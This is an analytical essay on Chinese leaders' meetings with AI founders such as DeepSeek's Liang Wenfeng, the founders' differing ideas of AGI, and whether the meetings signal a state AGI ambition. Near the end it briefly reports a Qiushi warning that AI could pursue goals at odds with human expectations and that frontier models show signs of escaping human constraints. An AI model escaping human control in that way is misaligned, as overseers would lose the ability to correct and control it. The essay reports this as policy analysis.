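The evidence for the other four absences is weaker because it depends on the press not having named them. The press accounts together identify 19 of the 31 entrepreneurs, leaving 12 unknown. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is so prominent that reporters searching the footage would probably have noticed its founder or chief executive. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were start-ups whose founders were much less recognisable. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, can be ruled out because he was born in the 1990s, and RIETI says that Wang Xingxing was the only guest born in that decade. Zhipu and MiniMax were probably not represented, but they cannot be ruled out.

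If that reading is correct, Liang was the only known guest whose company existed mainly to train large models. Alibaba and Tencent also train them, but they are far larger businesses built on shopping, games and messaging. Jack Ma did not represent Alibaba's work on AI. According to Bloomberg, Joe Tsai and Eddie Wu, the company's chairman and chief executive, decided to bet on AI in 2024, and neither is reported to have attended the meeting.

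Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax also had AGI missions in early 2025, so an AGI mission was not enough to get a founder invited. Unlike the other three, DeepSeek had a model known around the world. Xi may still have cared about AGI, since a leader who did might invite only the company that seemed closest to it. Missing the meeting did not put a start-up out of favour for long, as MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, attended Li Qiang's symposium within a year.

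## Which AI founders China's leaders met afterwards

Other heads of large-model companies addressed the premier both before and after Liang. Robin Li of Baidu did so in January 2024, Yan Junjie of MiniMax in January 2026 and, very probably, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI in April 2026. The table lists these appearances along with other meetings between top leaders and the heads of AI companies. It leaves out robot makers and chip designers, but includes two events in July 2026 at which no founder of a frontier lab is known to have spoken.

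| Date | Host and occasion | Company and its head | Did the head speak? | Company's stated aim or main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2024 | Li Qiang, symposium | Baidu, Robin Li | Yes | Commercial uses of AI |
| 13 March 2024 | Li Qiang, company visit | Baidu | Not known | Commercial uses of AI |
| 20 January 2025 | Li Qiang, symposium | DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng | Yes | AGI |
| 17 February 2025 | Xi Jinping, symposium | DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng | No | AGI |
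| 17 February 2025 | Xi Jinping, symposium | Alibaba, Jack Ma (co-founder); Tencent, Pony Ma | No | Online services, with AI as one part |
| 29 April 2025 | Xi Jinping, visit to AI centre | Infinigence AI, Xia Lixue | Presented products | Computing power for AI developers |
| 29 April 2025 | Xi Jinping, visit to AI centre | Energy start-up, Hamza Boukili | Yes, in a group discussion | AI for saving energy |
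| 19 January 2026 | Li Qiang, symposium | MiniMax, Yan Junjie | Yes | AGI |
| 10 April 2026 | Li Qiang, symposium | Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin | Very probably | AGI |
| 13 July 2026 | Li Qiang, symposium | Sugon, Li Jun (president) | Yes | Servers and computing systems |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping, World AI Conference | No founder known to have had a part | – | – |

### Robin Li and Baidu in 2024

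The readout in Science and Technology Daily lists Baidu's Robin Li second among the eight speakers at the January 2024 symposium. He was the only one from a company known for large models. Mo (2024), in *Premier calls for promotion of AI*, reports that Premier Li Qiang visited Baidu seven weeks later, on 13 March, along with the chip equipment maker Naura, a research institute called the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and a test zone for self-driving cars. He urged officials and companies to promote the application of AI, and linked this to "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology.

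DeepSeek is the only other company in the table with two such contacts within two months. By then Baidu had lost its place among the companies China's leaders met, and its founder, Robin Li, was absent from Xi's meeting in February 2025. The leaders may have come to prefer a company with an AGI mission. They may just as easily have wanted whichever company was doing best, since DeepSeek's technology had overtaken Baidu's.

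### Xi at a Shanghai AI centre in April 2025

On 29 April 2025, ten weeks after his meeting with entrepreneurs, Xi visited the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center. The city and its Xuhui district had opened it in 2023 for start-ups that build or use large models, and more than 100 companies had moved in. Four days earlier, Xi had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the wider leadership body from which the Standing Committee is drawn. He called there for China to gain a head start in the technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025).

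Xia Lixue, chief executive of Infinigence AI, had the clearest role of any company head in the visit. Xinmin Evening News (2025) reports that he introduced his company's products and technology to Xi. Infinigence supplies computing power to other AI developers, so its business depends on the large-model boom but does not require anyone to reach AGI.

Xi then joined about 30 young researchers and founders in a discussion of the "autonomous evolution of next-generation intelligent agents", meaning AI systems that act on their own and improve themselves. This is closer to AGI research than any other recorded topic of these meetings. The centre holds a discussion on AI every week, but officials plan Xi's visits in detail and would have approved the topic.

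Most of what the participants said about it is unknown. The first speaker was Wang Dianyi, a doctoral student who works on models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Another was Hamza Boukili, a French mathematics teacher whose start-up uses AI to save energy. Boukili was the only foreign professional to meet Xi on the tour, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chatting with President Xi on AI* (2025). Xi told him about visiting Nice in 1985, while an official in the port city of Xiamen, and seeing how far Xiamen lagged behind France in technology. He then asked whether France or China now had the better AI industry. Boukili told Xinmin Evening News that the question was hard to answer, and that he had chosen Shanghai.

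According to Xinhua (2025), Xi told the group that AI is a young cause and a cause for young people, who should tie their personal ambitions to the country's future. He then visited a shop on the ground floor, where he tried on smart glasses and asked how the products were selling. He also told Shanghai to be at the forefront of both developing and governing AI.

Xinmin Evening News lists two frontier labs, MiniMax and StepFun, among the centre's seven flagship companies, and Shine's *Go, Shanghai! City's rapid progress in AI development gets top-level endorsement* (2025) places both in the same district. Xi looked at models from several of the centre's companies and may have seen theirs, but none of these accounts names either company's founder among the people he met. Shine also quotes Peng Zhihui of the robot maker AgiBot, who believes in AGI and considers humanoid robots the most promising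 physical form for reaching it. It is not clear whether he spoke to Xi.

### Yan Junjie at the premier's symposium in January 2026

On 19 January 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder and chief executive of MiniMax, spoke at Li Qiang's annual symposium on the draft government work report. MiniMax had listed its shares in Hong Kong ten days earlier. This time the guests also commented on the draft outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national goals for 2026 to 2030, although the Party leadership had already settled the plan's main points.

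Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* identifies all nine speakers:

- Ming Ming, chief economist of CITIC Securities
- He Jia, vice dean of the finance school at Nankai University
- Yan Junjie of MiniMax
- Zhang Zhigang, chairman of State Grid, the state electricity network company
- Gong Qihuang, president of Peking University
- Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute
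- Wang Yongjun, president of Beijing Tiantan Hospital
- Zhou Liya, a choreographer
- Shi Yuqi, a badminton player

The readout again seems to group speakers by sector. It lists Yan after the two economists and directly before the head of State Grid, which puts him among the business guests, as Liang had been. There were no speakers from robotics, compared with two in 2025.

MiniMax, like DeepSeek, had an AGI mission, but it differed in having outside shareholders and a large consumer business. It reported 212 million users in more than 200 countries and regions and earned over 70% of its revenue abroad. Its 385 employees had an average age of 29, and nearly three-quarters worked in research and development. Zhang's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* put the company's market value at nearly HK$120 billion ($15.4 billion) on the day after the symposium, four years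 after its founding.

The premier was worried about weak demand at home and tariffs abroad, so he had good reason to want Yan as a guest. Yan could talk about selling a Chinese service to foreigners, raising money in Hong Kong and employing young graduates. Published accounts don't record whether he did, and the readout, as usual, summarises all the speeches together.

Li did not mention AI in the readout that Geopolitechs translated. He spoke of promoting emerging industries and innovation, but said more about fiscal and monetary policy, household demand and living standards. The same was true when Liang attended a year earlier. Having an AI founder present does not seem to have changed what the premier's published remarks covered in either year.

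Zhang and Geopolitechs both describe Yan as the second representative of an AI company to attend the premier's symposium, after Liang. They overlook Robin Li of Baidu. Their count is right only if Baidu, which was a search company long before it trained large models, is not considered an AI company. The omission matters because it makes it seem that the premier's first two AI guests both had AGI missions.

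### Yang Zhilin in April 2026

On 10 April, Li held a symposium on the economic situation. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting on economic situation* (2026) describes the guests as experts and entrepreneurs, a narrower group than in January. One of them was Yang Zhilin, the 33-year-old founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI* describes Yang as one of a select group invited to the meeting and says that participants offered their views. It does not explicitly say that he spoke, but he very probably did, since the people publicly named after the premier's symposiums are normally the speakers. The other guests included two economists, Guo Lei and Ma Guangrong, and Feng Boming, the chairman of a port company.

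Moonshot had just raised at least $700 million, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked its K2.5 model among the strongest open-weight models. The company pursues AGI, but Yang has also stressed the need to earn money. Startmag recounts a 2024 interview in which he imagined Moonshot's future as a mixture of OpenAI's technological idealism and ByteDance's business philosophy.

This time the premier did talk about AI, calling for deeper work on the AI Plus initiative and for companies to bring AI into manufacturing faster. Neither request has much to do with what Moonshot makes, a general-purpose model and chatbot. On 18 May Li visited companies in Beijing that develop intelligent robots. He called robots a key means of combining AI with advanced manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier stresses promoting deep integration of AI, advanced manufacturing* (2026), which does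 not name the companies.

Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) called Yang the standout guest and said that senior leaders had now met nearly every major Chinese developer of foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built. That is slightly overstated if it refers to meetings like those in the table. Zhipu, StepFun and ByteDance do not appear in any known guest list, though their leaders may have met officials on other occasions.

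### The July 2026 symposium without a frontier lab

Eight people spoke at the next symposium, on 13 July. iFeng's *重要节点，总理主持召开经济形势专家和企业家座谈会，8人现场发言* (2026) lists their posts. Four were economists and policy researchers. The four from business were Hou Qijun of the oil company Sinopec, Yu Donglai of the retailer Pangdonglai, Wang Zhijian of the machinery maker Shandong Heavy Industry, and Li Jun, president of Sugon.

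Sugon makes servers and supercomputers. If the organisers wanted one guest to represent computing, they chose a hardware supplier over the companies that train models. This single choice is weak evidence of a preference, because Yang had attended just three months earlier and the organisers may have wanted a different part of the industry.

Li's remarks are better evidence of what he wanted from AI. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, he calls for the large-scale commercial application of AI and other new technologies as part of a passage on replacing old sources of growth with new ones. The same passage covers the digital upgrading of factories and closer links between manufacturing and services. Elsewhere he asks for stable employment and new kinds of jobs. The readout includes no goal for how capable Chinese models should become.

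### Xi at the World AI Conference in July 2026

Four days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest annual event for the industry. It was the first time he had attended in person since the conference began in 2018. Ma (2026) reports in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* that Xi called for poorer countries to get more help using AI and for systems to be "secure and controllable".

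It is not clear which founders were in the hall. Xinhua (2026) counted more than 1,400 guests at the conference, and the heads of several AI companies were very likely among them, though being in so large an audience would reveal very little. No available account describes a founder speaking at the opening ceremony or talking with Xi.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as the conference was opening, and Fortune (2026) reported that it appeared to be catching up with the best American models. K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a record size according to Caixin Global (2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, calls the release "seemingly coordinated" with the event. DeepSeek had released R1 on the day Liang met the premier. Officials may have arranged one or both dates, but Moonshot could have chosen that week on its own because the industry was watching.

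In his reported remarks, Xi addressed governments and did not single out any company, but some of what he said directly affects AI companies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in DigiChina that he repeated China's commitment to open-source AI amid speculation that Chinese companies would soon stop giving their best models away. That commitment supports the way DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models. Xi also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that fits the American limits on chip sales.

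In the speech, he also called for new laws, systems to monitor risks and plans for emergencies. Schaefer expected these to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

The part most relevant to AGI was about risk. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS pointed out in DigiChina that Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and made his first known reference to a loss of control over AI. She was unsure whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Even if he did, a leader can worry about very capable AI without wanting his own country's companies to build it first. Speakers at the conference's main forum that day focused more on the economy. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that they saw AI as "a key variable to drive high-quality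 economic growth".

### What the invited founders have in common

The clearest pattern is in the premier's January symposiums, where he heard from the head of one company that trains large models each year: Robin Li in 2024, Liang in 2025 and Yan in 2026. Large models seem to have become a sector that the organisers regularly include. None of the three is known to have spoken at a second symposium, so there is no sign that the premier relies on any of them as a regular adviser.

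The three start-up founders also met the leaders at good moments for their companies. Liang had released V3 and was about to release R1, Yan had just listed MiniMax, and Yang had new funding and a highly ranked model.

Three of the four founders run companies with AGI missions, which shows that such a mission does not put officials off. It is weak evidence that officials look for one, because AGI missions are common among Chinese start-ups that train frontier models. Zhipu, which is not in the table, co-hosted a summit called AGI-Next in January 2026, at which Yang spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Officials who picked the most successful start-up at the time would nearly always end up with a founder who talks about AGI. The table contains no case in which officials chose between equally successful companies with and without an AGI mission,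 so it cannot show whether they were selecting for the mission or for success.

Xi, the more senior of the two hosts, has given frontier labs a smaller role. No founder of a company that mainly trains large models is known to have addressed him at a public event. Liang only listened when he met Xi in February 2025, and the AI company heads who spoke to Xi in Shanghai that April sold computing power and energy-saving software.

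This pattern rests on so few cases that one more name would noticeably change it. Four founders, if Yang is included, spoke to the premier in two and a half years. The premier held at least nine symposiums with experts and entrepreneurs in that period. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting to solicit opinions on economic work* (2024) covers one in April 2024, and the agency reported others in July 2024 and October 2025. Yicai's *China to Step Up Proactive Economic Policies, Premier Says* (2025) describes another in April 2025. Zhang and Geopolitechs called Yan the second AI guest, implying that no other founder of a large-model start-up had spoken at any of these four symposiums. But they missed Robin Li, so they could have missed someone else.

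Chinese and foreign media appear to have reported no further meeting between a top leader and the head of a frontier lab from August to early December 2026. Li held an economic symposium in October 2025 and may have held another in October 2026, with speakers who attracted no attention abroad. Private meetings would not appear in this record.

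## What Liang and other founders mean by AGI

Whether China's leaders share Liang's ambition depends partly on what he is trying to build. Before he met them, he had explained it in only two interviews, both with Waves, a publication of the Chinese media company 36Kr. A leaked transcript of a talk he gave to investors in May 2026 is much more detailed. The founders of MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu also talk about AGI but mean somewhat different things by it.

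### The Waves interviews of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, Yu asked Liang whether High-Flyer's new company would train a general model or one for finance. Liang answered that the company would work on AGI. He thought large language models were probably a necessary step, because human thinking may be a process of putting words together. If so, human-like intelligence could emerge from a model trained on language. He called this a conjecture and said he was most excited to find out whether it was true.

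Liang put research before revenue. He ruled out building apps or models for particular industries, and said that if he had to find a commercial reason for the project, he probably couldn't, because basic research earns so little. He planned to publish most of the results so that even the maker of a small app could use large models cheaply.

By the second interview, in July 2024, V2 had started a price war, but in ChinaTalk's translation Liang says that the ultimate goal is still AGI and that providing cloud services is not the main goal. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. DeepSeek's staff did not agree on the route, and the company had bet on three areas: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text). Liang valued mathematics and code because, as in the board game Go, a computer can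 check the result, so a model may be able to teach itself to a high level. DeepSeek used this idea to train R1, which it released six months later. DeepSeek was therefore already directing its research toward AGI when Liang met the premier.

Liang described open source as more of a cultural practice than a commercial one. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that doing so earned the company respect and gave its researchers a sense of achievement. In his view, a team that kept having new ideas would outlast any advantage from secrecy.

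ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only curiosity about AGI, not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. Liang sounded closer to the government when he talked about China. He told Waves that the country had benefited from other people's inventions for 30 years and should become a contributor as its economy developed, a view an official could share without knowing what AGI is.

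### How reliable the leaked transcript is

The investor meeting lasted three hours and 44 minutes. Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions. The transcript spread on Chinese social media in late July 2026.

The best evidence that the leaked document is genuine comes from *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, a National Business Daily article by Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026). An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were authentic. DeepSeek did not answer their questions, and Feng (2026) also reported that the company had not confirmed the document. A Chinese outlet called elsewhere had collected Liang's remarks from several sources, and the 52 it published on iFeng describe the same route to AGI, though some may come from the same file. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so angry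 about the leak that he paused a new funding round.

The exact wording is less reliable. The business site Huxiu warned that its version was produced with speech recognition software and AI editing, and that it had no recording to check the text against. In the full version on the financial site Gelonghui, an investor asks why continual learning has to come before "general intelligence". Liang replies that building it by hand would take too much data and labour. His answer makes more sense if they were discussing robots, so "general intelligence" is probably an error introduced by the software or the editing.

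Liang was speaking in private, but he wanted his listeners to invest, so he had a reason to make AGI sound achievable and profitable. Unlike in 2023, he said he had no doubt that it would have enormous commercial value. He also told the investors that a full turn to commerce was very far off, which he is unlikely to have said just to please them.

### From reasoning models to robots

In the transcript, Liang describes AI progress as a staircase on which every step depends on the ones below. Language models are the bottom step, and reasoning models such as R1 were the step for 2025. Liang thought reasoning models had already overtaken the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming but were still not AGI.

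The step for 2026 was agents, which are models that carry out a task over many actions, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Liang wanted Chinese companies to concentrate on general agents, starting with ones that write code, and to put off specialised agents for finance or medicine. He expected agents to reach a limit too, before they could replace an employee.

The missing ability is continual learning. Liang said that AI already outperforms people when it has complete instructions and all the relevant background, but that nobody can realistically provide all of that. A new employee spends two months getting to know a company and then understands a request to call "Xiao Wang" over. Someone has to tell an AI model who Wang is, what he does, where to find him and what to watch out for when approaching him. A model that could learn as the employee does over those two months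 could do the employee's job.

Liang admitted that DeepSeek did not know how to build such a model. He said that as of May 2026 nobody had found a method that worked well, and that his researchers had promising ideas but had not got any of them to work. He compared the search to a lottery, since anyone in the company may try an idea and doing so takes few computing chips, but no one can predict whose idea will succeed.

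Once a model can keep learning, Liang expects it will be able to do almost everything people can, including AI research, so it could develop its own successor. He calls this the singularity, a word futurists use for a sudden runaway acceleration in technology, but he thinks the name is misleading because he expects a long, gradual process. When an investor asked whether there would be a tipping point, he said no, but that progress would still speed up because AI can accelerate AI research. DeepSeek was already trying to use this effect. It wanted its next model to be useful first to its own developers, which Liang considered the fastest way to reach AGI. Its models still worked alongside people rather than on their own.

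Liang came closest to defining AGI when he told an investor that, leaving robots aside, he hopes it will develop the next version of the model. This is a narrower test than OpenAI's definition, which covers most economically valuable work, though Liang expects a model that can do this one job to be capable of nearly all the others.

Liang puts robots last in his order of steps. He considers them unavoidable eventually, because people mostly need food, clothes, housing and transport rather than computers, and he mentions housework and care for the elderly as uses for them. But he says developing robots now would be exhausting, while after the singularity the models could do most of the work. He likes this order because it is the easiest, and he told the investors that it let his staff avoid overtime.

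This plan comes closest to the government's own goals in care for the elderly. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks officials who support embodied AI probably have China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce in mind (Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). But Liang would build the robots after AGI, whereas the government promised immediate funding for embodied AI in its 2025 work report.

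Liang also keeps DeepSeek out of much of what other AI companies do. It does not work on 3D or video generation, or on world models, which predict how a physical environment will change. Multimodality, one of his three bets in 2024, is now only a component, like web search. He calls DeepSeek's chatbot and its sales to businesses by-products of the work on AGI, and says the company at one point did not even want to keep maintaining its chatbot service.

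Liang has given up some income for this approach. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and he believed that customers would use about as much if prices doubled. He called this restraint a strategy that makes AGI more likely, arguing that a company that tries to keep all the profits from AI will lose to one content with less. He now also made a business argument for open source, saying that at these prices other companies could not run DeepSeek's models more cheaply than DeepSeek did, so it lost no sales by publishing them.

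Liang told the investors that he would certainly achieve AGI if his team stayed together. Later in the meeting he admitted that nobody yet knew how to solve continual learning, so his confidence is weak evidence that he will succeed.

ChinaTalk points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. Xi did mention a possible loss of control over AI in his Shanghai speech two months later.

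### Yan Junjie, Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie

Yan Junjie of MiniMax talks about AGI mainly in terms of who should benefit. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2025, he said that AGI would become a reality, that it had to serve the many, and that no single company would build it alone (MiniMax, 2025). He did not define AGI or say when it would arrive, but he described an early form of self-improvement, in which AI generated or supported more than 70% of MiniMax's code and better models helped build still better ones. According to Qian, Yan believes that AGI is inherently multimodal. MiniMax also runs Hailuo, a video generator that Liang would consider a distraction. Its users had made more than 300 million videos in six months. Qian says many people in the Chinese industry see MiniMax as purely commercial, with no ambition to build AGI. Yan's AGI mission may therefore affect his company's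 decisions less than Liang's does.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has said more about how to build better agents than about what AGI would be. In January 2026, three months before he met the premier, he told the AGI-Next summit that models needed to learn more from the same amount of data and handle much longer texts, according to ChinaTalk's summary. Moonshot's K2 could already use tools for 200 to 300 steps in a row. Handling longer texts is another way to tackle the problem of the new employee, since a model that can read a company's files needs less explanation. Yang also wanted future models to have more "taste", whereas Liang told his investors that AI already had enough taste but lacked continual learning. Yang explained why he pursues AGI by quoting his own chatbot, Kimi: giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not stop progress.

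Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua University, takes the human mind as his model. At the same summit he said AI still lacks people's combined senses, lasting memory, ability to keep learning, and self-awareness. He thought it might one day be conscious. He also spoke of superintelligence, but meant only that a computer's storage, programming and search might together exceed human abilities in certain areas. Like Liang, he expects AI to manage long tasks on computers and phones before it moves into the physical world. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wants robots to play a larger part. In an interview that Qian quotes, he describes giving an artificial brain hands and feet so that it can act on the world and learn from the results. He said this shortly before Zhipu listed its shares, when he had good reason to sound visionary.

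Of these founders, only Liang offers a test that outsiders could apply, which is whether a model can develop its successor without human help. People would find it much harder to agree on whether a machine had the kind of mind Tang describes. None of the founders has given a firm date. Liang's guess in 2024 implied a date between 2026 and 2034. When an investor asked him again in May 2026, he said Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even that year. He added that this would not yet be AGI, because the models would still have to learn continually. Tang expected a new approach to AI in 2026 but did not say it would produce AGI. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he calls making models bigger the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence. Liang still believes bigger models are better and says DeepSeek has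 too few chips to find out where the limit is.

Qian argues that Chinese researchers generally expect AGI to require experience of the physical world, while American labs expect to get there by automating AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, aims to have an AI that can build its own successor by 2028. Judging by the transcript, Liang's view is much closer to that of the American labs. If China's leaders adopted the view that Qian considers typical of Chinese researchers, they would be agreeing more with Zhang Peng or Unitree's Wang Xingxing than with Liang.

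### Tongyong rengong zhineng

Officials and founders can also mean different things by the Chinese term for AGI, tongyong rengong zhineng. Rengong zhineng means "artificial intelligence", and tongyong can mean either "general" or "all-purpose". A chatbot that writes letters, translates and fixes spreadsheets is already all-purpose, so an official who calls for tongyong rengong zhineng may want a machine that matches people at most intellectual work, or only a better version of what companies already sell.

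In an official example, the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" tongyong rengong zhineng, in Qian's translation. The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (tongyong da moxing) to advance alongside models for particular industries. Qian accepts that Beijing's use of the term in 2017 could safely be read as general-purpose AI, but argues that this reading no longer works because the plan lists general-purpose models separately. This is a good reason to think the drafters meant something beyond today's models, but the passage does not define the term, so it is unclear how far beyond.

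Liang's meaning is easier to establish because he gives examples. In the transcript he mostly uses the English abbreviation AGI, and Li and Wen add the Chinese term, tongyong rengong zhineng, in brackets to explain it. So in their article the Chinese term means a model that can develop its own successor, though the plan's wording does not require that ability.

The English abbreviation "AGI" is not always clearer. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examined Way to AGI, a Chinese site that has had more than two million visitors, and found only two articles about AGI as a concept. Much of the rest teaches people how to make money from AI products. The same piece describes Zhipu as the only Chinese AI start-up besides DeepSeek that openly claims an interest in AGI. That leaves out Yan, who had already spoken about AGI at the World AI Conference, and Qian's later article counts several more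 companies.

### What else DeepSeek offered in early 2025

DeepSeek would have been attractive to a government with no interest in AGI at all:

- Its models were cheap. Liang had told Waves that everyone should be able to afford AI, and low prices suited a government that wanted AI in factories, hospitals and schools.
- Its weights were open. ChinaTalk describes a wave of Chinese businesses and government offices connecting DeepSeek to their internal systems after R1, though it considers much of this a fad.
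- It trained its researchers in China. Liang told Waves that if the world's top 50 specialists were not in China, perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.
- It had succeeded despite American chip controls, though still with Nvidia chips.

Mu-ming Poo, a prominent Chinese neuroscientist, praised R1's performance and low training cost in a Liberation Daily interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But he did not rank R1 with real breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

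Liang attributes these strengths to DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI. In 2024 he said that a company that only wanted to make apps could reasonably copy the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, but that DeepSeek had designed its own because it was aiming for AGI and had to get more out of limited resources. A government can still welcome a cheap model without caring about its maker's AGI goal.

The organisers could easily have known about DeepSeek's mission. Both Waves interviews were public well before January 2025. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's English-language service, ran translated excerpts on 27 January and reported that Liang had founded DeepSeek to advance AGI. That was a week after he met the premier and three weeks before he met Xi. Yan and Yang had also talked about AGI in public before they were invited. But the organisers could just as easily have known about DeepSeek's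 prices, open weights and staff trained in China, so we can't conclude that they invited Liang because of its mission.

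## The argument that the meetings show a shared AGI ambition

Some observers think the meetings show that China's leaders share the founders' ambition to build AGI. They argue from three premises: the leaders knew that the labs were trying to build AGI, they chose the founders partly for that reason, and when Xi publicly honours someone, he commits the Chinese system to what that person is doing. How convincing the argument is depends on what it means to share the ambition, which a leader could do in at least four ways.

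### Four ways to share the ambition

The least demanding form of a shared AGI ambition is a belief that AGI is possible, and there is now fairly good official evidence of this. In mid-November 2026, the Party journal Qiushi warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might threaten human survival. Qiushi repeated the warning on its website on 27 November, adding that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the original article the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article may still have expressed the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

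The warning came 21 months after Xi met Liang, so it is weak evidence of what Xi thought in February 2025. The best earlier evidence concerns his advisers. According to ChinaTalk, Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI. The leadership had taken advice from a scientist who considered AGI worth planning for, though he may not have discussed it with them.

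A leader may also expect AGI soon, which people in the industry call being "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines the term as believing that AI will probably surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive tasks within years rather than decades, and that this justifies very large investments now. It found no clear evidence in early 2025 that senior Chinese policymakers believed this. Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" in January 2026, but he put it on the same level as quantum computing and biotechnology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). Someone who expected machines to match human intellect within a few years would probably have set AI apart from the other two.

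A leader who thought AGI was possible would not necessarily want China to build it first, and might prefer that nobody build it. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Beijing and Washington agree that the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and lead economically and militarily. Xi has said that he wants China to take a leading role in setting those standards, according to Zheng (2026) in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*. But the most powerful AI at a given time need not be AGI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who attended Xi's meeting with the entrepreneurs, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI, though he had diplomatic reasons to say this regardless of what he believed.

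Finally, a leader may commit state resources to AGI, which means giving it money, chips and people that other projects then go without. A government that doesn't expect AGI soon might still fund research as insurance against another country building it first.

Liang thinks AGI is possible, guessed in 2024 that it was two to ten years away, and spends his companies' money trying to build it. It is less clear that he wants China to build it first, because he publishes DeepSeek's models for foreigners to use.

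### What the leaders knew and why they chose these founders

The officials who vetted the guests very probably knew what the labs were trying to build. They could have read Liang's two interviews, as well as Yang Zhilin calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie compared the pursuit of AGI to the Long March, the Communist retreat of 1934 and 1935 that is central to the Party's account of its history. Government and industry also met often. In January 2025 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, helped chair the launch of a Bank of China programme to finance AI, with the main economic and technology ministries present.

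It is harder to know what officials understood by the mission, because tongyong rengong zhineng has a double meaning. There is also no evidence of how much of what the vetting found reached Li Qiang or Xi. The premise is safe if it means only that the organisers knew about the missions.

The argument depends most on the claim that the leaders chose the founders partly for their AGI missions, and the evidence for that claim is poor. The best evidence is that three of the four founders of large-model companies who addressed the premier, counting Yang, had such a mission. But these missions are common among Chinese start-ups that train frontier models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests otherwise. It says Chinese AI companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, and names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. It should also have included Yan and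 Yang.

Xi's guest list is the best evidence against the premise. Around the time of the meeting, Eddie Wu said that Alibaba's ultimate goal was AGI, which he described as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities, but Alibaba's known guest was Jack Ma, not Wu. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, the first speaker on the official list, does not share the founders' ambition. According to Qian, Ren argues that China's task is to solve practical development problems with AI, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence. Wang Xingxing of Unitree, who also spoke, does believe in AGI, but he could speak about his successful robot company as well. If the organisers had wanted Xi to hear the case for AGI, they could have asked Liang to speak.

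### Whether an honour from Xi commits the system

Chinese officials watch Xi closely for guidance. At Politburo study sessions, the leaders hear a lecture and Xi then gives his views. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 session about AI that these sessions let Xi signal his preferences to the bureaucracy. His remarks can turn up in policy years later. ChinaTalk gives the example of the industry ministry's 2021 guidelines on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, which quoted remarks from a 2019 study session. A front-row seat at Xi's symposium could have worked in a similar way, making officials who saw Liang there slower to obstruct DeepSeek and readier to use its models.

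In the blockchain case, however, the ministry had remarks about blockchain to quote. Neither published text of Xi's speech to the entrepreneurs mentions AI, so an official who wanted to follow it would have worked on bank loans, unpaid bills and arbitrary fines. Officials could still infer from Liang's presence that Xi approved of DeepSeek, but they would have had to guess which part of its work he liked, and the easiest guess was the part they could use. According to ChinaTalk, the enthusiasm for DeepSeek that spring went into applications, with companies adding its model to products ranging from Tencent's messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

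Official favour in China can also be temporary. Xi's public promises to private entrepreneurs in November 2018 held for only about two years before the campaign against technology companies. Inviting a founder to a symposium is therefore unlikely to commit the state to that founder's research goal.

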